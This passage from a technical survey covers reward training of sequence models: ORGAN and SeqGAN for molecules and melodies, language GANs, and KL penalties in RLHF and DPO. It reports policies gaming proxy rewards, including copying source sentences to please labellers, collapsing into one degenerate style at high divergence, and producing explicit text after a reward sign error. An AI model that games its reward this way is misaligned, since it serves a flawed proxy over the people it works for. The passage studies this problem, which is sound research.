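ORGAN extends SeqGAN, in which the whole reward for a finished sequence y is the discriminator's output, D(y). The generator is an LSTM and the discriminator is a convolutional network.

A single score for the whole sequence does not show which tokens earned it. One unmatched bracket can ruin a SMILES string, but plain REINFORCE gives every token in that string the same low reward, including the sensible ones before the bracket. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate value for each token. Once the generator has produced the first t tokens, it completes the sequence N times by sampling the rest, and the discriminator scores all N results. The value of token t is the average score:

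Q_t = (1/N) Σ_n D(y_1, …, y_t, completion n)

For the last token there is nothing to complete, so its value is just D(y). The generator then moves its parameters in the direction

Σ_t Q_t ∇_θ log π_θ(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Suppose the completions score 0.4 on average before the generator adds the stray bracket and 0.05 afterwards. These averages are the values of the token before the bracket and of the bracket itself, so with a baseline of 0.2 the update makes the first more likely and the second less likely. On average this gives the same gradient as scoring whole sequences, but with less noise. However, with ten completions per token, a string of 51 tokens requires sampling 500 additional strings.

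The generator first trains by maximum likelihood, and the discriminator then learns to separate the generator's samples from real data. After that, the two networks train alternately. The generator makes one or more updates while the discriminator stays fixed. The generator then produces as many new samples as there are real examples, and the discriminator trains on both.

During the generator's turn, the discriminator is a fixed proxy that the generator can exploit. Training therefore depends heavily on the balance between generator and discriminator updates. When Yu and colleagues let the generator make many updates per turn, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator became outdated and its scores misleading. Training was stable when they retrained the discriminator after every generator update.

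### ORGAN's mixed reward

Guimaraes and colleagues add a second term to SeqGAN's reward:

R(y) = λ D(y) + (1 − λ) O(y)

Here O is the chosen metric, scaled from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the method is plain reward training with no influence from the discriminator, and at λ = 1 it is SeqGAN. The reward contains no frozen reference model, so after pre-training the discriminator is the only link to the data.

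That link has limited strength. Because D lies between 0 and 1, it can change a molecule's reward by at most λ, whereas a log-odds reward or a KL penalty has no such ceiling. Suppose that ordinary molecules all have the same score and that one exploit, which never occurs in the data, scores higher by Δ. An ideal discriminator gives the exploit D = 0. If the policy produces the exploit with probability q and otherwise keeps the data's proportions, the ideal discriminator gives every ordinary molecule 1/(2 − q). Training settles where the two kinds of molecule earn the same total:

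λ/(2 − q) = (1 − λ)Δ

At λ = 0.5, the exploit is absent from the output while Δ is below 0.5. It makes up a third of the output at Δ = 0.6, three quarters at 0.8, and all of it at 1. At λ = 0.04, a value used in a later test of ORGAN, the exploit appears once its advantage Δ reaches about 0.02 and makes up all of the output at about 0.04.

ORGAN also guards against collapse by dividing the reward of a repeated sequence by its number of copies. A molecule that appears ten times in a batch receives a tenth of its reward each time. This discourages exact repeats but not near-copies, such as carbon chains of slightly different lengths. Guimaraes and colleagues note that a huge number of valid but uninteresting strings can be made from "C" and "O" alone, and suggest that a measure of chemical similarity could replace the count of copies.

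They also tested a variant with a Wasserstein discriminator, OR(W)GAN. An ordinary discriminator can become so accurate that it gives all generated molecules nearly the same low score, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. If two distributions do not overlap, their Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 however close they come, but their Wasserstein distance shrinks as they approach each other. In its practical form,

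W(p_data, π) = (1/K) max over D of ( E_{y ~ data}[D(y)] − E_{y ~ π}[D(y)] )

where D may be any function whose value changes by at most K per unit of distance between two inputs. This D is a score on an open scale and no longer a probability. The ceiling of λ therefore disappears, but λ = 0.5 also no longer means that the two parts of the reward have comparable weight.

### What happened to the molecules

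Guimaraes and colleagues trained on 5,000 molecules chosen at random from a set of 134,000, each with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms. They pre-trained the generator for 250 epochs (passes through the data) and the discriminator for 10, then trained with rewards for up to 100 epochs at λ = 0.5. They used drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and solubility as separate objectives. They calculated the solubility score from logP, so a high score means that a molecule is oily, not that it dissolves well in water.

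| Objective | Method | Valid strings | Diversity score | Drug-likeness | Ease of synthesis | "Solubility" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maximum likelihood | 75.9% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| None | SeqGAN | 80.3% | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Drug-likeness | ORGAN | 88.2% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Drug-likeness | OR(W)GAN | 85.0% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Drug-likeness | Reward only | 97.1% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
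| Ease of synthesis | ORGAN | 96.5% | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Ease of synthesis | OR(W)GAN | 97.6% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Ease of synthesis | Reward only | 97.7% | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| "Solubility" | ORGAN | 94.7% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| "Solubility" | OR(W)GAN | 94.1% | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| "Solubility" | Reward only | 92.7% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

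The discriminator lowered the score most on the solubility task, where training on the reward alone reached 0.78 and ORGAN only 0.55. Guimaraes and colleagues explain that this score favours very simple strings, such as the single atom "N" or "CCCCCC", and that reward-only training scored well by producing them. Sequence Tutor's policy found much the same exploits despite its KL penalty. With a discriminator, the policy produced more complex molecules, so part of the drop in score probably doesn't reflect worse molecules.

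String length is the clearest sign that the discriminator held the policy near the data. Models trained with a discriminator kept the training set's average of 15.42 characters. With reward alone, the average fell to 9.4 when the objective was ease of synthesis and rose to 21.3 when it was drug-likeness. However, length is easy for a discriminator to detect, particularly here, because Guimaraes and colleagues padded all strings to the same size with a filler character. The discriminator may therefore have controlled length without controlling subtler chemical features.

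Staying close to the data also has a drawback. When Guimaraes and colleagues trained for drug-likeness, the best generated molecules scored about as high as the best in the training data, and none came near the maximum of 1. They point out that in drug and materials discovery, the outliers may be the most valuable.

In a further run, the training objective changed after every epoch, giving each of the three objectives 33 epochs. ORGAN then scored 0.52 for drug-likeness, 0.71 for ease of synthesis and 0.53 for solubility, close to its scores when trained on each objective separately. A policy that had collapsed into exploiting one score would lose reward when the objective changed, so the rotation may itself have given some protection against such exploitation.

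### What the diversity score measures

Guimaraes and colleagues conclude that the adversarial setting guarantees non-repetitive samples, but their diversity scores for plain ORGAN do not support this. Its samples were less diverse than those from reward-only training on the drug-likeness task (0.55 against 0.80) and the ease-of-synthesis task (0.92 against 0.96), and about as diverse on the solubility task (0.76 against 0.75). Only the Wasserstein variant produced more diverse samples than reward-only training on all three tasks.

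But the score does not measure variety among the generated molecules. It compares each of them with a random subset of the training set. Benhenda (2017), in *ChemGAN challenge for drug discovery*, calls this external diversity and contrasts it with internal diversity:

External diversity = average distance between a generated molecule and a training molecule

Internal diversity = average distance between two generated molecules

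The distance is one minus the fraction of structural features that two molecules share. If a policy produces only one molecule, and that molecule shares no features with the training set, the policy has an external diversity of 1, the maximum, and an internal diversity of 0. Moving away from the data can therefore raise the score that Guimaraes and colleagues used, even when the policy has collapsed.

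The table fits this reading. Maximum likelihood and SeqGAN, which had no chemical objective to pull them away from the data, scored 0.64 and 0.61, and nearly all the reward-trained policies scored higher. The Wasserstein variant trained for ease of synthesis scored a perfect 1.00, but its drug-likeness fell by 59%, from 0.48 to 0.20. Its "solubility" of 0.84 was higher than that of any policy trained for solubility. Easily made, oily molecules that bear little resemblance to drugs, most obviously carbon chains, would produce this pattern. The low score of 0.55 for plain ORGAN trained for drug-likeness may then mean that it stayed closer to the data, which is what a designer wants from an anchor.

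For melodies, Guimaraes and colleagues used a better measure, the average number of edits needed to turn one generated melody into another. They trained the model on 1,000 folk tunes and rewarded either small steps between notes or perfect fifths, which are consonant intervals.

| Objective | Method | Variety between melodies | Score on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maximum likelihood | 0.22 | – |
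| Perfect fifths | Reward only | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Perfect fifths | ORGAN | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Perfect fifths | OR(W)GAN | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Small steps | Reward only | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Small steps | ORGAN | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Small steps | OR(W)GAN | 0.13 | 0.62 |

Plain ORGAN's melodies were more varied than those from reward-only training on both tasks, which is the best evidence for the claim. But they also scored lower on the objective, and a policy that has moved less towards a reward usually keeps more variety, with or without a discriminator. A fair test would have compared the two methods at equal scores, for example by stopping reward-only training earlier. The Wasserstein variant was less consistent, and on the small-steps task its melodies varied less than those of the maximum-likelihood model.

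Benhenda measured the internal diversity of molecules generated by models pre-trained on 15,000 compounds from ZINC, a database of purchasable chemicals. In one experiment the reward was an average of several properties that an early version of ORGAN had used as its drug-likeness score. One of these was novelty, so the reward favoured molecules outside the training set. After 200 epochs, 97% of the strings from reward-only training scored above 0.8, but their internal diversity was zero, meaning they were essentially one molecule. ORGAN with λ = 0.8 did only slightly better, with about 94% of its strings scoring above 0.8 and an internal diversity among them more than a hundred times lower than that of ZINC molecules with equally high scores.

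In Benhenda's other experiment, the reward was a molecule's activity at a dopamine receptor, as predicted by the model that Olivecrona and colleagues had used. At λ = 0.5, ORGAN kept its variety but learned almost nothing about the objective. After 60 epochs, only 6 of 32,000 strings had a predicted activity above 0.8. The policy hardly ever sampled an active molecule at the start, and it could get reward more easily from the discriminator. At λ = 0.04 the policy did learn. After 30 epochs its active molecules were far more varied than those from reward-only training. After 60 epochs they were less varied, and both sets were much more uniform than known active molecules, so at this low weight the discriminator had only delayed the collapse.

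The size of these differences is uncertain. In *Molecular Sets (MOSES)*, a set of tests for molecule generators, Polykovskiy, Zhebrak and colleagues (2018) applied the same formula to a different selection of molecules from ZINC and obtained an internal diversity of 0.86, compared with Benhenda's 0.33. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the ratios between their scores.

Benhenda also saw the discriminator become too good for the generator. It soon separated real from generated molecules perfectly, although it still gave generated ones an average probability of being real well above zero, so the generator received some training signal. This happened even at λ = 1, where the reward includes no chemical objective. Benhenda took this as a sign that the generator could not reproduce an ordinary drug-like dataset, and recommended solving that problem before adding any objective.

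### How well ORGAN matched its training data

Keeping a generative model close to its data should at least keep its molecules similar to real ones. Preuer, Renz and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to measure this similarity in *Fréchet ChemNet Distance*. They feed the generated and real molecules into ChemNet, a network trained to predict biological activity, and record the activations in one of its last layers. The distance compares the means and covariances of these activations, so it rises if the generated molecules are unrealistic or too uniform.

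A fresh sample of real molecules scored 0.22, and an LSTM trained by maximum likelihood scored 1.62. Six policies trained to produce molecules active at the dopamine receptor scored between 24.14 and 47.85. They included Benhenda's ORGAN and reward-only policies and two of Olivecrona and colleagues' REINVENT policies. A trivial rule-based generator scored 58.76. Preuer and colleagues stress that these scores are not a comparison of methods, since a policy that specialises in one receptor should move away from the average molecule. However, ORGAN's molecules were further from real ones after 60 epochs than after 30, so the discriminator had not stopped the drift.

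*GuacaMol* (2018), a benchmark from BenevolentAI, is a more direct test because its models only had to imitate their training set, a selection from the ChEMBL database. All its scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The KL score compares the distributions of properties such as weight and logP. The ChemNet score is exp(−0.2 × d), where d is the distance of Preuer and colleagues.

| Measure | Real molecules | LSTM (maximum likelihood) | Variational autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder | ORGAN |
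|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.870 | 0.822 | 0.379 |
| Unique molecules | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.841 |
| Molecules not in the training set | 0.000 | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.687 |
| KL score | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.267 |
| ChemNet score | 0.929 | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.529 | 0.000 |

ORGAN's ChemNet score rounds to 0.000, which implies a distance of more than about 38, compared with about 0.5 for the LSTM. GuacaMol's developers suspected mode collapse. They ran ORGAN with settings that others had tuned for ZINC, which may have put it at a disadvantage on ChEMBL, but they did the same with the two autoencoders, and both did much better. One of these, the adversarial autoencoder, also contains a discriminator, although it acts on the network's internal codes rather than on finished molecules. The result is therefore stronger evidence against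 ORGAN's design than against discriminators in general.

GuacaMol also tests how well models generate high-scoring molecules. For these tasks, the LSTM was fine-tuned on the best of its own samples for 20 rounds, without a discriminator or a KL penalty. About 77% of its top molecules passed filters that remove unstable or otherwise unsuitable compounds, the same share as among the best molecules already in ChEMBL. For three search methods without a pre-trained neural network, the share was between 22% and 40%. A good starting model and a short period of optimisation were enough to preserve quality on these tasks.

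MOSES provides less evidence about ORGAN. GuacaMol's ORGAN code came from the MOSES repository, but the MOSES results that Polykovskiy and colleagues published in March 2019 include no score for ORGAN. They cover a recurrent network, two autoencoders and a graph-based model. Two of ORGAN's developers also helped to create MOSES, so a MOSES evaluation of ORGAN would not have been fully independent.

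*MolGAN* (De Cao and Kipf, 2018), the closest successor to ORGAN, had the same problem more severely. It also mixed a Wasserstein discriminator with a chemical reward, but its generator produced a whole molecular graph at once instead of a string. Nearly all its molecules were valid, but a generator can easily achieve this by repeating a few safe molecules. When MolGAN was trained for drug-likeness, only about 2% of its molecules were unique, compared with 69% for ORGAN, and De Cao and Kipf acknowledge that the method is susceptible to mode collapse.

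### Why GANs for text fell out of use

Some of the evidence for SeqGAN came from an artificial test. Yu and colleagues used a random LSTM as the true source of data, trained generators on 10,000 of its sequences, and then measured the average negative log-probability of the generators' samples under that LSTM. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and maximum likelihood 9.04, where lower is better. They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry whether short poems were written by a person. The experts judged SeqGAN's poems to be human 54% of the time, compared with 42% for poems from maximum likelihood and 60% for real poems.

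Both tests reward quality and ignore variety, so a generator that always produced the same excellent poem would do very well. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed how much this matters by changing only the sampling temperature of a model trained by maximum likelihood. The temperature α divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens, which gives better but less varied text.

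On the artificial test, where lower scores are better, four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. The maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of α = 1, 5.50 at α = 0.4 and 4.58 at α = 0.001. The last score is the best in the comparison, although at that setting the model produces the same sequence almost every time.

Caccia and colleagues therefore ran each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which let them compare quality at equal diversity. Single scores often don't allow this comparison. A common measure of quality is BLEU-5, the overlap of five-word phrases with real text, and the corresponding measure of repetition is Self-BLEU-5, the overlap among the generated sentences. On a set of news sentences, SeqGAN scored 0.09 on BLEU-5 and 0.27 on Self-BLEU-5, while maximum likelihood at α = 0.8 scored 0.32 and 0.41. SeqGAN's text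 was thus more varied but much worse, so these scores alone don't show which model is better. The curves showed that for any level of diversity a GAN reached, some temperature gave the maximum-likelihood model equal diversity and higher quality.

The comparison, if anything, favoured the GANs. Caccia and colleagues built their own version of SeqGAN with improvements from several later papers, and tried 300 combinations of settings, six times as many as for maximum likelihood. The best versions used long pre-training and the smallest learning rate, so they barely moved from the maximum-likelihood solution. Most of the official GAN programs they tried were prone to extreme mode collapse, which made the published results hard to reproduce.

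They also recorded a sharp drop in the generator's entropy as soon as adversarial training began. Lower entropy, like a lower temperature, makes individual sentences look better, which could explain why earlier researchers saw an improvement. The drop is expected, since SeqGAN's reward contains no entropy term.

SeqGAN was designed to reduce exposure bias, which should hurt maximum likelihood most on long sentences, but maximum likelihood still beat the GANs there. Caccia and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of adversarial training on discrete tokens did more harm than exposure bias. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also ranked maximum likelihood above the GANs, using measures that combine quality and diversity in one number.

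Better engineering narrowed the gap between language GANs and maximum likelihood. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) describes ScratchGAN, which did slightly better than maximum likelihood on one measure of overall similarity to real text. On another measure, the maximum-likelihood samples were more diverse, and neighbouring words in ScratchGAN's samples fit together somewhat less well. These mixed results gave little reason to switch, because maximum likelihood also took less compute and was easier to tune. Discriminator rewards for sequences returned in 2025, for example in the music accompanist of Wu and colleagues, which uses a KL penalty alongside the discriminator.

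## Language models trained on human preferences: what the KL penalty changes

Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the proxy reward is a neural network trained to predict which of several answers a person would prefer. Researchers at OpenAI added Sequence Tutor's KL penalty to RLHF in 2019. The penalty keeps the policy's text fluent, and a large enough coefficient stops training from going badly wrong. But in the best-known measurements, a policy trained with the penalty gave no better answers than one trained without it that had drifted equally far from the reference model.

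### A penalty on every token

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Paid labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used PPO to train the policy on the usual penalised reward, r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where x is the passage, y the policy's continuation and r the reward model's score.

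The log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually subtract each token's share of the penalty at that token and add the reward model's score only at the end. The policy therefore gets immediate feedback about an odd word, but the algorithm has to infer which tokens contributed to the final score.

The penalty for a single unusual token is small. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.05, the penalty is β log 10. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, so the penalty would be about 0.07. They had scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 across the reference model's samples, so it takes more than a dozen such tokens to cancel one standard deviation of reward.

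The researchers gave three reasons for the penalty. It rewards entropy, it keeps the policy's text within the range that the reward model can judge, and in some tasks it defines part of the goal. In one such task, labellers chose the most positive continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty and used a sentiment classifier as the reward, the policy continued a romantic passage with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

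Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

e_t = (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

β_(t+1) = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 12, the error is 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the maximum for one step. If the policy stays at 12 nats, β doubles after about 35 steps. The researchers set targets of 10 nats for positive text and 6 for vivid description. With a target, the designer no longer has to match β to the scale of the reward, but still has to decide how much divergence is safe.

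After training on only 5,000 comparisons, the policy wrote text that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vividness. The summaries turned out less well because the policy learned to copy whole sentences. In its Reddit summaries 71% of sentences were copied, and in its news summaries 98% were. Labellers still preferred these to summaries written by people, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copying because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. The penalty could do little to prevent the copying, since the reference model already copied some of the time. Sequence Tutor's penalty failed to stop the "N" molecules for a similar reason.

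In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to produce only such text, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The penalty preserves fluency whatever the reward favours, so it kept the text fluent but did not prevent the explicit content.

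### Summaries at 250 nats

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and supervised their labellers more closely. Their reference model had already been trained to imitate summaries written by Reddit users. After reward training, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters produced summaries that labellers preferred to the users' own 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

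To find out how far they could optimise policies against a reward model, the researchers trained policies against an earlier version of it, using a range of β values, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the users' summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

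Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy that had reached a KL divergence of 250 nats. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended by swearing and pleading for help. Posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a colleague who watched Netflix all day produced almost the same text, each with the phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The policy had collapsed into a single style, though the researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

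The task limited summaries to 48 tokens. If these summaries were about that long, 250 nats is roughly 5.2 nats per token, which means the policy typically gave each token it chose about 180 times the probability that the reference model gave it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, extended the method from summaries to general requests. It kept the per-token penalty against over-optimisation and added a second anchor:

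E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ E_{z ~ pre-training data}[ log π(z) ]

The last term is ordinary maximum likelihood on the pre-training data, with weight γ. It pulls the policy towards real text through the forward KL divergence, without a discriminator. The developers added it because reward training had reduced performance on public language benchmarks. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on answers to the training prompts, so it restricts the policy's behaviour on other text only indirectly.

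Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. The pre-training term hardly changed their preferences, but it helped on tasks that the reward did not cover.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole rise and fall of quality takes a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score as the true reward, so they could measure it for any answer by running the model.

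They first had a policy generate pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero.

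Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The original model generates n answers, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure has an exact formula. Let u be the fraction of the reference model's answers that the proxy scores below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density n u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. This density is also the ratio π/π_ref, so

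KL = E[ log( n u^(n−1) ) ] = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

since the average of log u for the best answer is −1/n. Best-of-4 has a divergence of only 0.64 nats, and best-of-1,000 about 5.9. The ratio π/π_ref never exceeds n, so no answer can become more than n times as likely as before. PPO has no such ceiling.

One prompt in the experiments was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is therefore an imperfect judge of riddles too. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold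 model, and any gap between the gold model and people's judgements is additional.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward followed simple curves when plotted against d = √KL:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

RL: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between methods. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimisation later reduces it.

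For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b). The peak therefore lies at a KL divergence of a²/(4b²), and the gold reward there is a²/(4b). It is back at its starting value when the divergence is four times as large. For RL, the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at ln d = a/b − 1. The divergence at the peak is

KL_peak = exp( 2(a/b − 1) )

and the gold reward there is b exp(a/b − 1). If a/b = 3, the peak comes at e^4, or about 55 nats. With the invented values a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the RL curve runs as follows:

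| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.61 |
| 250 | 15.8 | 0.38 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0.00 |

The first 10 nats bring almost four-fifths of the greatest possible gain, and 25 nats bring 94% of it, so a designer who stops well short of the peak loses little. The peak is hard to predict because its position depends exponentially on a/b. If b were a seventh smaller, a/b would rise from 3 to 3.5 and the peak would move from 55 nats to 148.

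The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula fitted the new results well. The RL formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably does not hold for very small divergences. Several alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, but there was no theoretical reason to reject them.

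Larger proxies had smaller values of b, while a hardly changed for RL, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons improved the results, but making four passes over the same ones did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

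Gao and colleagues also consider why the gold reward falls at all. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with a proxy score of s, the average gold reward is then

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of any improvement in the proxy score is real. Noise of this kind inflates the proxy score, but the gold reward still rises as long as the proxy score does. The gold reward falls only if there is another kind of error, such as noise with heavier tails. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping.

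### What changing β did

The experiments so far used no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy of the same size, using several values of β. A larger β made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. But at any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so in this respect the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

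At the same divergence, penalised runs did have higher proxy scores, but their gold scores were no higher, so all of the extra proxy reward was error. The penalty probably raises proxy scores by discouraging changes that don't increase the proxy reward, so that more of the divergence comes from changes that do. The closed-form optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence, but approaching it helps only if the proxy is accurate.

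The penalty is still useful in practice because a run that settles at 20 nats stays there without monitoring, while an unpenalised run continues towards the peak and past it. But choosing 20 nats or a value of β requires evidence from outside the training.

This result may not hold generally. Gao and colleagues mostly kept PPO's default settings, and saw some evidence that the finding could be particularly sensitive to them. Even their runs without a penalty were constrained, because PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. That limit slows the growth of the divergence, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain. The gold reward also scores answers one at a time, so two policies with the same average score could differ greatly in the variety of their answers. Maintaining variety was one of the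 reasons Stiennon and colleagues gave for using the penalty.

Different methods can reach the same KL divergence with different amounts of optimisation. PPO moves much further from the original model than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at equal proxy reward, labellers rated the two methods' summaries about equally good, although the PPO policy had diverged further. A policy can accumulate divergence through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, such as a shift between equally good phrasings. A well-targeted change can also alter its behaviour substantially with only a small divergence. A KL limit that proved safe for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for PPO.

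New labels can do more than a tighter penalty. If developers split the training into k rounds and train a fresh reward model on new comparisons before each, every round covers a distance of only d/k. Gao and colleagues add up the rounds under the assumption that a and b stay the same:

R(d) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

In the example above, four rounds would raise the gold reward at 55 nats from 0.74 to about 1.76. Gao et al. did not test this prediction, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. The extra rounds reduce only the errors that b describes, not the ordinary noise that makes a proxy too optimistic from the start.

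### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. A standard model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l equal to σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). DPO therefore minimises

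−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

over a fixed set of comparisons. The policy acts as its own reward model, and β again controls how far it moves.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation still occurs when there is no separate reward network for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell.

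Many runs with a small β performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO, which targets a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one, kept the divergence lower and over-optimised less. With 6.9 billion parameters, the IPO model's performance declined little or not at all.

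The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, without establishing which formula is correct.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a training objective that many policies can satisfy equally well. The loss depends only on how the policy's probabilities change for the answers in the dataset, so some of these policies move probability to answers that nobody has compared. Within each model size, a model's accuracy in ranking the two answers had no visible relation to the quality of its summaries. Correcting for length, a well-known weakness of DPO, changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the decline. Developers sometimes add another term to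 keep the policy close to the data. Lambert describes a version of DPO with a maximum-likelihood term on the preferred answers, which keeps them probable in absolute terms and not only relative to the rejected ones.

### Newer judges and more data

In recent experiments with much stronger models, gold ratings still rise and then fall. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with an online form of DPO, in which a language model judges fresh pairs of the policy's stories throughout training. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the gold ratings, on the Elo scale used in chess. In one run, where the policy and training judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by the end of training, even though DPO's β tied the policy to a reference model. On the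 usual Elo scale, the final policy would win only about 15% of comparisons with the policy at its peak.

The training judge in that run was reasonably good by ordinary standards. It generated reasoning before each verdict and agreed with the gold judge on 83% of held-out comparisons between human-written stories. The same model without special training agreed on only 60%, yet the policy trained with it finished slightly higher, at 542. Judges that gave verdicts without reasoning were less accurate on the held-out stories, but the policies trained with them reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings.

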